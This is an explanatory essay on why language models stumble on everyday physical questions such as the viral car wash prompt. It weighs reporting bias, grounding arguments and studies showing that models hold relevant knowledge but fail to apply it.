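The argument fits proofs and code well, but answers about everyday situations can also be checked automatically. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, notes that developers can extend the method beyond mathematics and code. The car wash question has a one-word answer, and a developer could write thousands like it with an answer key. The obstacle may be priorities more than feasibility. Karpathy seems to have allowed for this, since anonymous notes on the talk, jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*,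 list two other influences he mentioned: what the laboratories choose to work on and what is worth money.

Checkable rewards also don't explain why models discuss philosophy so fluently, since no software can mark an essay on free will. Reporting bias explains this better, because people have written many such essays and argued their points in full. The two explanations complement each other, since checkable rewards account for strength in proofs and code, while reporting bias accounts for strength in discussion. Neither has been tested with the experiment that would settle the matter for typed questions, which would train otherwise identical models with and without a large supply of everyday physical problems.

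### What text gives away indirectly

The main objection to this explanation, which Gordon and Van Durme raised themselves, is that text can imply a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A sentence about putting a laptop in a bag implies that the bag is bigger.

A reader who had never seen a color could still learn a good deal about how colors relate to each other, which makes color a useful example, since it seems like something only sight could teach. Phrases such as "reddish orange" and "yellowish orange" place orange between red and yellow, and the near absence of "reddish green" suggests that red and green are not neighbors. A system that tracks which words occur together has the same clues.

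Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested a related skill, matching colors to objects. They hid the color words in sentences from Wikipedia and had models choose among 11 colors. The larger version of BERT, an early language model, got 56% right. Always choosing the color that appeared most often with the noun in a separate set of sentences would have scored 36%. With further training on such sentences, BERT reached 70%. But the correct answer was always the word Wikipedia had used, and Wikipedia has the same bias as other text. The most common color for a banana in their data was green. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what people write about colors, and is only indirect evidence that it has learned what color things are.

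Shwartz and Choi also found that the models gave some probability to all the everyday actions, including ones the phrase counts missed, and estimated the frequency of blinking and eating better than the counts did. But the models exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying so much that, overall, their estimates were further from the real frequencies than the raw counts were. When asked to continue a story about a man turning on a faucet, one model had the water run in a steady stream and another had a fire break out. Shwartz and Choi concluded that models partly overcome reporting bias and partly amplify it. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so these results show only that models could recover some of what text leaves out even then.

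Color may also be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues observe that black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, so a model can learn the word from one and apply it to the other. A model can't learn "before" this way, because the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam. A model's success with colors is therefore weak evidence that it can handle positions, sequences and plans.

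Omission is a doubtful explanation for the car wash example, though. Few people have written that a car must be at the car wash to get clean, but anyone who describes sitting behind the wheel while the brushes turn implies it.

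## Second explanation: the models lack senses and a body

Developers could in principle correct reporting bias by adding the missing text, but some philosophers and psychologists think that no amount of text would be enough. People learn what "heavy" and "spill" mean partly by lifting and spilling things, while a model trained on text learns only from other words. Such a model lacks grounding, a link through perception, action or feeling between a word and what it stands for. If errands require more grounding than proofs or philosophical essays do, a system without senses or a body will do worse on errands.

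### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know from experience what people tend to write about. Harnad thought the task was impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition leads only to more symbols the learner can't read. He added in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

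Harnad's solution was that some words get their meaning directly from the senses. A child who sees many horses learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. The child learns "stripes" in the same way. If the child is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, that definition is enough to recognize one at first sight. Only a base set of words has to be learned through the senses, and the rest are grounded through definitions that use those words.

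Harnad also described a mistake much like the modern ones. A program of the time might answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then answer as if a phone disappears when someone hangs up and leaves the room. He blamed the lack of grounding, and expected that programmers who fixed one such mistake would keep finding others.

In another footnote, though, Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If a system does everything its makers want with ungrounded symbols, they have no reason to ask for more. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Typed conversation depends much less directly on the senses than either.

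The programs Harnad criticized followed explicit rules. A language model is a neural network, a system that learns patterns from examples, and Harnad had hoped that such networks would connect words to what the senses deliver. A network that receives only text has no sensory input to connect words to, so Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, still denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes. He also admits he is surprised by how much it can do without grounding, and suggests that regularities in language that have an effect only at enormous scale may be helping it.

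### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the words themselves) has no way to learn meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts one person off and replies in their place. The question is whether the other islander will notice.

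*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, retells two of the tests. In one, the islander builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for comments. In the other, an angry bear is chasing the islander, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for advice. The octopus has never come across coconuts, sticks or bears and has only words to work with, so Bender and Koller invite the reader to conclude that it will fail.

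Bluffing is harder with the bear than with the catapult, because a vague compliment might pass as a comment on a catapult, but advice about a bear has to work. The bear example also shifts the argument from what the octopus's words mean to what the octopus can do, and a conclusion about the first doesn't settle the second. If the octopus replies "hold the sticks above your head to look bigger, and back away slowly", the islander, who has eyes and hands, connects those words to the real sticks and bear. The octopus only needs to know how sticks, size and frightened animals are related, and people's conversations can convey a good deal of that.

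Whether the octopus fails also depends on what it has overheard. The islanders may never have mentioned bears, in which case it would fail for lack of information, and so might a person who had never heard of them. Language models, however, have read a great deal about bears. Most people who could give good advice about a bear also learned it from words, although they have held sticks. To show that the missing senses are to blame, we would need to know that the octopus would still give bad advice after overhearing everything people can say about bears and sticks, and a thought experiment can't establish that.

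The argument is much stronger as a narrower claim about recognizing the objects that words refer to. If a coconut sank to the sea floor, the octopus might not recognize it as the thing the islanders had been discussing, because their messages never connected the word "coconut" to an object the octopus had encountered.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, questions whether meaning requires that kind of recognition. Pavlick's example is the name of a grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers have never met her or seen a picture, yet the name refers to her when they use it, because they got it from someone who knew her. A language model's words could refer in a similar way, because it learns them from human writing. Harnad's zebra example suggests the reply that readers who have never met Jean Pavlick have met other people. One word can borrow its grounding from other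 words, but this doesn't show that all of a system's words can do so at once.

A more testable idea in the same article is that the concepts a model learns from text might be isomorphic to those of a system that can see, meaning that each concept has a counterpart in the other set and the relations between concepts are the same in both. Any calculation with one set could then, in principle, be done with the other and give the same result, so the missing senses need not affect typed answers. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods, where someone who is shown north and east can immediately work out south and west because they already know how the four directions are arranged.

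Pavlick and a colleague tested this by giving language models a few examples that paired words for colors and directions with representations of the colors and directions themselves. In one test, the examples covered the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then often name colors distant from pink and red, such as navy. They did significantly better than chance but were far from perfect, so text had taught them part of how colors relate to one another. But colors and compass directions have an unusually neat structure, so success with them is weak evidence about words such as "grip" or "wobble".

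### Simulating the scene

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gives a different reason why a body might matter. He argues that when people think about an event, they partly re-create what it would be like to perceive it and act in it. Someone wondering whether a sofa will go around a landing may picture turning it. The imagined sofa stops at the wall because real sofas do, so the person doesn't need to recall a rule about solid objects. A model that reasons in words has to have learned that the sofa can't slide through the wall, because a sentence in which it does is as easy to write as one in which it gets stuck.

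Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, use this difference to explain the gap. They argue that people's simulations inherit constraints from experience with the physical world, while language models simulate events in words and symbols. On this account, a model can solve difficult abstract problems because the structure of language is enough to solve them, but still get easier problems wrong when the answer depends on experience of the physical world. Han and colleagues also think this is why a model that explores several versions of an event can produce versions that contradict each other.

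Their paper is theoretical, and its evidence that models make physical and spatial errors comes from a 2020 study, which is older than any model in current use. The claim about abstract reasoning fits proofs, which are series of written steps, better than it fits essays about grief or pain. Models have no more experience of bereavement than of staircases, but they discuss both fluently.

Han and colleagues propose an experiment. A researcher would write pairs of problems with the same logical structure, one in abstract symbols and one about a physical or spatial situation, and give both to the same model with the same amount of computation. They predict that the model will be less accurate on the physical version and that extra attempts will help less with that version.

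The first prediction could come true for a reason unrelated to bodies, because only the physical version requires the model to identify which facts in the story matter. The experiment therefore needs a third version that also requires this but describes an everyday situation that isn't physical, such as dividing an inheritance.

### Comparing models' ratings of words with people's

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of data on this question in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared how people and models rate about 4,442 English words, using existing human ratings from the Glasgow Norms (829 participants) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 participants).

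The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were non-sensorimotor, meaning they weren't about a particular sense or movement. They included how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine a word is. Six were sensory: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The other five were motor, and measured how much people experience what a word refers to through actions of the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, or the torso. A participant might rate how much they experience "flower" by smelling, and then how much by moving their torso.

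Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM and an early version of Gemini. They calculated how closely each model's ranking of the words matched each person's, and how closely people's rankings matched each other's. The table shows the number of dimensions on which a model's agreement with individual people was not significantly lower than people's agreement with one another.

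| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, 4 of 24 for the sensory ones and 2 of 20 for the motor ones. The standard is not very demanding. One person's ratings are quite idiosyncratic, so a model that simply predicted the average rating could agree with individuals better than they agree with each other. The failures on the sensory and motor dimensions are therefore more informative than the successes on the others.

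In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues looked at all the dimensions of one kind together. They represented each word as a list of numbers, such as its six sensory ratings, and used the distance between two lists to measure how different the words were. "Pasta" and "roses" both smell strongly, but "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" because it also looks and tastes similar. The researchers then checked whether word pairs that were far apart for people were also far apart for the models.

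The match was again best for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but the two companies' models differed. For OpenAI's models, the sensory match was only slightly worse, by 0.13 standard deviations, while the motor match was worse by 1.87. For Google's models, the sensory and motor matches were both much worse, by 2.46 and 2.24, and did not differ significantly from each other. The steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor therefore describes the overall result but not every model.

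Some of the results fit poorly with the view that a body is essential. GPT-4 succeeded on two motor dimensions, including the one for hands and arms, where it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other. All four models also met that standard when rating how exciting words are, although people feel excitement partly in their bodies. The models did not match people significantly better on abstract words than on concrete ones. The mismatch depended on what the researchers asked about a word, so a model could be as far off about the bodily associations of "justice" as about those of "flower".

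### What pictures added

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. To see whether the images helped, Xu and colleagues first measured how closely each dimension is tied to sight in people's ratings. The correlation was strong for how easy a word is to imagine (0.69) and almost zero for taste and for movements of the torso. They then checked whether the models trained on images had improved most on the dimensions closest to sight.

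The newer models improved more on dimensions closer to sight. This closeness accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. The benefit extended beyond sight to related dimensions such as touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and the developers don't publish enough detail to separate their effects, so Xu and colleagues present this as a pilot analysis. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can produce at least some of the same improvement.

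Xu and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the poor results for movement. People may have to move to learn such things, or they may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, which would be reporting bias again. In their commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, learning from words is harder to distinguish from learning from the senses. Xu and colleagues accept that text might eventually supply what the senses do, but only inefficiently. They cite an estimate that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

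### Teaching a model the ratings

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap without giving a model new senses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a specific task. The training data were human ratings of 2,358 words on the 11 sensory and motor dimensions. In each example, the model had to give one rating from 0 to 5, such as how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing.

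They then tested the model on 1,572 other words, comparing distances between words in much the same way. The correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

These results count against the strongest form of the grounding view. The ratings of 2,358 words gave the model no direct information about the other 1,572, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to rate them. It seems to have learned from fine-tuning how to use that knowledge. (GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so some of the knowledge may have come from them rather than from text.) Before fine-tuning, the model's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, probably because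 it used the scale differently from the participants rather than because it had no information about which things people can see.

A model trained on human ratings is still borrowing the experience of people with bodies, as a defender of the grounding view can point out, but that is true of everything a language model learns, and it doesn't make the model's answers wrong. A more serious worry is that the model learned only how to produce ratings. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. On 5 of the 11 dimensions, this version's ratings were no better than those of the model without fine-tuning. The benefit of training on ratings may be just as limited when the model has to answer questions. The researchers don't report testing this, so their results don't show whether a model with more human-like ratings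 gives better practical advice.

### From a different representation to a wrong answer

Missing senses can explain bad advice only if the model represents objects and actions differently from people and that difference causes the mistake. Xu and colleagues provide fairly good evidence of a difference in the models of 2023, but they measured it through ratings. They had to reword the question because the models kept replying that they had no biological body. The new version asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, so a low score could mean that a model was bad at predicting people's answers to a survey.

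There is much less evidence that the difference causes mistakes. If it did, models that learned mainly from text should have particular trouble with things people learn by hand. But in the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, questions about folding fabric and pouring liquids were among the easiest for such models. The same tests also give the grounding view some support. The models were poor at working out where a piano is after someone turns, and having a body makes it easy to keep track of left and right. A direct test would be to improve a model's match with human ratings and check whether it then makes fewer mistakes about everyday situations. A more ambitious test would be to give models video or control of a robot.

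This explanation is most plausible when the necessary knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how firmly to hold an egg or whether a full pan is too heavy for one hand. The car wash case is different because it is easy to state that a car has to be there to get washed, and nobody needs to know how a car feels or sounds to see why that matters.

Barsalou's view still suggests one way a body could help. A person who imagines arriving at the car wash on foot may notice that the car isn't there, even though nobody asked where it was. A model could get the same result by writing "you arrive on foot, and the car is still at home" before it answers. It has the words it needs, so the difficulty may be getting it to write that sentence.

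## Third explanation: the knowledge is there but goes unused

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post later drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

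The third explanation is that models already know a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, but don't use that knowledge when they answer. The 50 meters is a salient cue, a stated detail that pulls the answer towards the usual response, which for such a short distance is to walk. The car's presence is a hidden prerequisite, an unstated condition that must hold for the plan to work. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that the need to bring the car makes models lean less towards walking, but not enough to change the answer for six of the seven models tested.

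### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the car wash question. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose "walk". When Opper asked each model ten more times, 33 never chose "drive" and only 5 always did. The other 15 varied, including GPT-5, which correctly chose "drive" seven times.

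The reason given in most of the wrong answers was that 50 meters is a short walk and driving would waste fuel. Some also included the fact that should have changed the answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those replies. In Opper's *10x run results*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote several times that the user would have to drive the car there anyway, but chose "walk" all ten times. In some of these replies, it described the walk as a separate first trip to look around or pay.

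A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the prerequisite, either. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose "drive" the first time, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In ten later tries, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

Many people suspected that humans would fail too, so the data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven models did better and 46 did worse.

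Careless clicking probably explains only part of the human result. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and the rest picked at random, the rest would have to make up 57% of the participants. More likely, a good number of people read the question and chose "walk". The question is therefore not so easy that nearly everyone gets it right at once. People may still accept the answer as soon as they hear the reason, but Rapidata didn't test that.

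The wording may also mislead people. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a critic who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". By Grice's maxims, someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that either would work. A cooperative listener might assume that the car is already there, or that the person only wants to see how long the line is. Some of the 28.5% who chose "walk" may have read the question that way.

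Wunderlich compares the 71.5% of people who were right on a single try with GPT-5's seven right answers in ten tries, but the 71.5% doesn't show how consistently each person would answer. If Rapidata had asked each person ten times, many might have been right every time and others never. The comparison with people is more informative for the 33 models that never chose "drive", because they did much worse than a typical group of people.

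The exact question is no longer very useful as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted by IBM, says models have since learned it from Reddit. Her colleague Chris Hay says the failures come mostly from small models and models with "thinking" switched off. Opper's results match his explanation only loosely, since the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right all ten times and Kimi K2 Thinking only twice.

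### Tasks that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, by Wu and colleagues, tests how general the problem is with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

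A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan or a number. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the items, and eight passed fewer than 30%.

As with *Humanity's First Exam*, these rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept an item only if a strong model failed it. When a model spotted the problem in an item too easily, the researchers had another version written that hid it better. They didn't test people on the items, which contain six numbers on average. Given the human result on the much shorter car wash question, people might not pass them all.

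Some models noticed the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items and passed 27.1%, so when it noticed the problem early, it went ahead about 62% of the time. Wu and colleagues also give a figure of 86.2%, but that excludes all cases where the model noticed the problem and declined. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem and carried on much less often, on 13.2% of the items.

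Carrying on with the calculation is sometimes reasonable. A helpful person might say that the funnel won't hold sand, then work out the number of trips for someone with a bucket. Under the scoring rules, any reply that spots the problem early and continues with a lengthy calculation counts as a failure, so the 44.0% may include sensible replies as well as ones that contradict themselves.

### Asking about the fact alone

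To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on. They asked about each case in three new ways. The first added a hint that the task might be impossible, and the second told the model outright that the question was a trap. The third removed the task and its numbers and asked only whether a statement of the underlying fact was true. The table shows how often the models then passed.

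| Second question | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Told it is a trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppressed knowledge the models already had. Their experiment supports this less strongly than the high percentages suggest. The researchers retested only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it isn't surprising that the model could recognize it again. They didn't retest the cases in which a model never noticed anything wrong, which matter most. The third version also presented the model with a true statement, such as that a funnel can't hold sand. Because the experiment included no false statements, a model that agrees with everything would pass.

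Another of their experiments covers the missing cases. They put a short instruction before every item, telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions would allow the task. With the instruction, the share of items on which GLM-5.1 missed the problem completely fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell from 43.0% to 5.0%. The instruction didn't identify what was wrong with any particular plan, so the models must have supplied that themselves, which is the best evidence in the study that they had the knowledge.

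The pass rates more than doubled, to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models now rarely missed a problem completely, so most of the remaining failures must have been replies in which the model raised some objection but didn't handle it as the scoring rules required. A more rigid instruction, which made the model write a verdict on feasibility first, worked less well. Wu and colleagues suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

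SaliTrap also can't show whether the instruction makes models too suspicious, because none of its tasks is possible. A model that objected to every request would never miss a problem. This is a concern because *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) found that the prompts that improved answers worked by getting models to mention the prerequisite, and that models also mentioned it when a change to the question had made it irrelevant. They might, for example, tell someone to take the car even if the person were only going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

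The same paper treats the failure as a routing problem, in which the knowledge exists inside the model but doesn't reach the part of the computation that determines the answer. It supports this by measuring and altering the internal activity of two open models. It also finds that some models apply the prerequisite too rarely and others too readily, so an instruction to "check the prerequisites" would help the first kind but could make the second worse.

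### Is unused knowledge a physical problem?

This explanation is not specific to physical objects. A salient cue could just as easily hide a legal or social prerequisite, and SaliTrap includes such cases. In one, a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

Averaged over the 12 models, the pass rate was 22% for plans in which a tool lacked a necessary property and 23% for those in which the surroundings prevented something from working. It was 31% both for plans that broke a rule, like the one with the tokens, and for plans that needed time to run backwards or the body to do something impossible. Some of this difference may be due to the numbers in the items, because pass rates fell as the count of numbers rose. The tool and surroundings items contained 6.9 and 6.6 numbers on average, compared with 5.9 for the rule items and 5.4 for the ones about time and the body.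 The models also failed more than two-thirds of the rule items, which shows that the problem extends well beyond physical matters.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compares more kinds of question, testing eight models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category, implicit physical constraints, closely resembles the car wash question. For example, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The models averaged 40.0% in this category, tied for the lowest of the 20.

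That figure comes from very little data. Each category has five questions, and the totals imply three attempts per question for each model, although the paper describes ten. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, scored 0%, so the other six must have averaged about 53%. The best score was 73%, or 11 of 15 answers correct. Tang designed the questions to be easy for people but had no human baseline.

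The scores in the other categories fit the third explanation better than they fit a specifically physical weakness. The category that tied for last, at 40.0%, is spatial and tests whether someone could see a thing from a given place. But models also scored only 50.0% on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word and 51.7% on questions that invite a stereotyped assumption. They did much better on questions designed to bring out common misconceptions about physics, scoring 73.3%. Tang concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to activate it, though the study measured only whether their answers were right.

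If the third explanation is correct, the important difference is whether a problem states its conditions. Questions about errands mostly leave out the kind of conditions that proofs state, so models would do worse on errands even if they knew as much about cars as about prime numbers. They should also have trouble with an abstract problem that looks familiar but leaves a necessary condition unstated.

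### Prompts that stop working

Jo's study separates missing information from unused information more directly, though only for one question and one model. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times on each prompt, with a distance of 100 meters instead of 50. With no added instructions, the model was never right. When Jo told it that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it was right 30% of the time. When Jo instead had it write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it was right 85% of the time. This format comes from job interview advice and adds no facts about the car.

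The model's answer seems to have depended on what it wrote under "task". In all 17 correct answers, it described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones, as getting the person there. Once the model has written a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is the natural continuation.

Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected 19 of the 20 wrong answers it had given without added instructions. The question is leading, as Jo acknowledges, and nearly gives the answer away. "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of whether the model could find the mistake itself.

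The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then tested the four-step format inside the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

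Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", which encouraged it to answer before it had reasoned. One reply from a separate trial fits this explanation well. The model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps, found that the car had to be there and recommended driving. But the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and added many rules about style and numbers. To show that the order was to blame, Jo would have to change only the order. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the newer model may have needed the format less than the perfect score suggests.

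The 6 correct answers with the second profile are also less impressive than they look, because by Jo's automatic scoring only 2 of them mentioned that the car had to be there. Another 5 of the 20 replies mentioned it but did not recommend driving, so even replies that stated the fact often got the answer wrong.

### Whether people reason the same way

People also fail to apply things they know. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people often said it would get warmer. The human participants averaged 71% over the whole test.

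Small changes that shouldn't have mattered had large effects. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People know that a stove doesn't heat a stew on the table, so they seem to have answered by associating stew with stoves, much as answers to the car wash question are based on the short distance. Participants who saw a question again after getting it wrong tended to repeat the mistake, so inattention is unlikely to explain all the errors.

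Models had trouble with many of the same problems as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model, averaged 61%, and its results across the kinds of problem correlated at 0.89 with people's. Studdiford and Lupyan also looked at attention heads, the components inside models that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a problem, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

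Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, so the whole familiar scene prompts the answer more than an abstract rule does. The evidence from attention heads applies directly only to models, because researchers can't switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way. Some of the human mistakes may also be reasonable guesses about what the writer meant. For example, few people writing a story about stew would mention turning on the stove unless the stew was about to go on it.

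The best models in the study also made mistakes that were less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average. Yet GPT-5.2 is on Opper's list of models that never chose "drive", so a model can do better than people on a broad set of everyday problems and still fail every time on one that most people get right.

### In what sense does the model have the knowledge?

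If mentioning 50 meters is enough to displace a piece of knowledge, someone might reasonably deny that the model has it. That depends partly on what counts as having knowledge. A model that can say, when asked, that a funnel won't hold sand has the knowledge in a weak sense. In a stronger sense, it must also use the fact unprompted when a plan depends on it. Much of the evidence for the third explanation shows knowledge only in the weaker sense, and some of it comes from questions that supply most of the answer.

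Studdiford and Lupyan discuss a similar distinction between competence, what a system's internal representations would allow it to do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. They note that people who can explain what makes a number even still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number. Hardly anyone would conclude that these people don't know what an even number is, so it would be inconsistent to conclude from the same kind of slip that a model knows nothing about car washes.

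Someone who has made the car wash mistake once will probably remember it, but a model can accept a correction in one conversation and make the same mistake in the next. Danilevsky explains that this happens because the model doesn't learn from the correction unless its developer trains it again.

The objection applies most strongly to models that fail every time. A model that is right seven times out of ten for the right reason has the fact in a usable form, even if it uses it unreliably. For a model that is always wrong, the claim that it has the knowledge needs separate evidence, such as a correct answer after an instruction that doesn't hint at the solution. Jo's four-step format provides that evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. Nobody has published the same test for most of the 33 models that never chose "drive", and some of them may not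 have connected washing a car with where the car is.

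## Fourth explanation: physical mistakes are easier to see

The first three explanations assume that language models really do worse on everyday physical situations than on abstract discussion. The fourth is that much of the difference comes from people noticing physical mistakes more easily. If a chatbot tells someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed, anyone can see that the car would still be at home. But if it writes that justice means balancing the claims of the individual against the needs of the community, few readers will check whether that sentence rules anything out or fits the example in the next paragraph, so they may not notice if the answer is just as poor.

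Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 answers, whether they are about physical situations or abstract topics. If readers notice 90% of the physical mistakes and 20% of the abstract ones, they will find 4.5 mistakes per 100 physical answers and 1 per 100 abstract answers. If they are also three times as likely to post a physical mistake they notice, they will post 13.5 physical mistakes on social media for every abstract one, although the model is equally unreliable on both.

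Physical mistakes are not always obvious, though. In Rapidata's survey, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash, so some of them might have accepted the same advice from a chatbot. It is probably easier to spot someone else's mistake than to avoid making it, especially when a friend has posted it as a joke, but the survey didn't test that.

### Which mistakes people collect

Some researchers deliberately look for embarrassing mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions by three "virality criteria". Each question had to be easy to explain, be solvable without expertise, and have "Shock Value", meaning that a failure by a leading model "appears logically absurd and starkly incompatible with its perceived capability ceiling". A vague paragraph about justice would fail all three criteria because explaining what is wrong with it takes another paragraph.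 Rojas reports that Google DeepMind launched the test with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail.

These criteria suit a test of whether models are reliable where people expect them to be. But the test can't show whether models do worse on everyday questions than on abstract discussion, because nobody searched abstract discussion for failures in the same way. SaliTrap has the same limitation, since Wu and colleagues kept only items that a strong model failed. The "Shock Value" criterion doesn't especially favor physical subjects, though. Many of the questions that met it are about letters, symbols or instructions, where a mistake is just as easy to see.

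Tests of expert knowledge also collect questions that models get wrong. The reviewer instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, assign a score of 0 to any question that is too simple and that models can already answer. Models' failures on these tests seldom become jokes because few people know the right answers. The instructions also require a single, objectively correct answer and exclude questions that are subjective or about what is ethical. These rules make sense for questions that need an answer key, but they leave out the discussion in which models seem most fluent. A model's reputation for talking well about justice therefore depends mainly on readers' impressions.

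Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a related criticism in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. Researchers instead focus mostly on tasks where the two differ, such as playing soccer, which is easy for people, and searching the web, which is easy for machines. They have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

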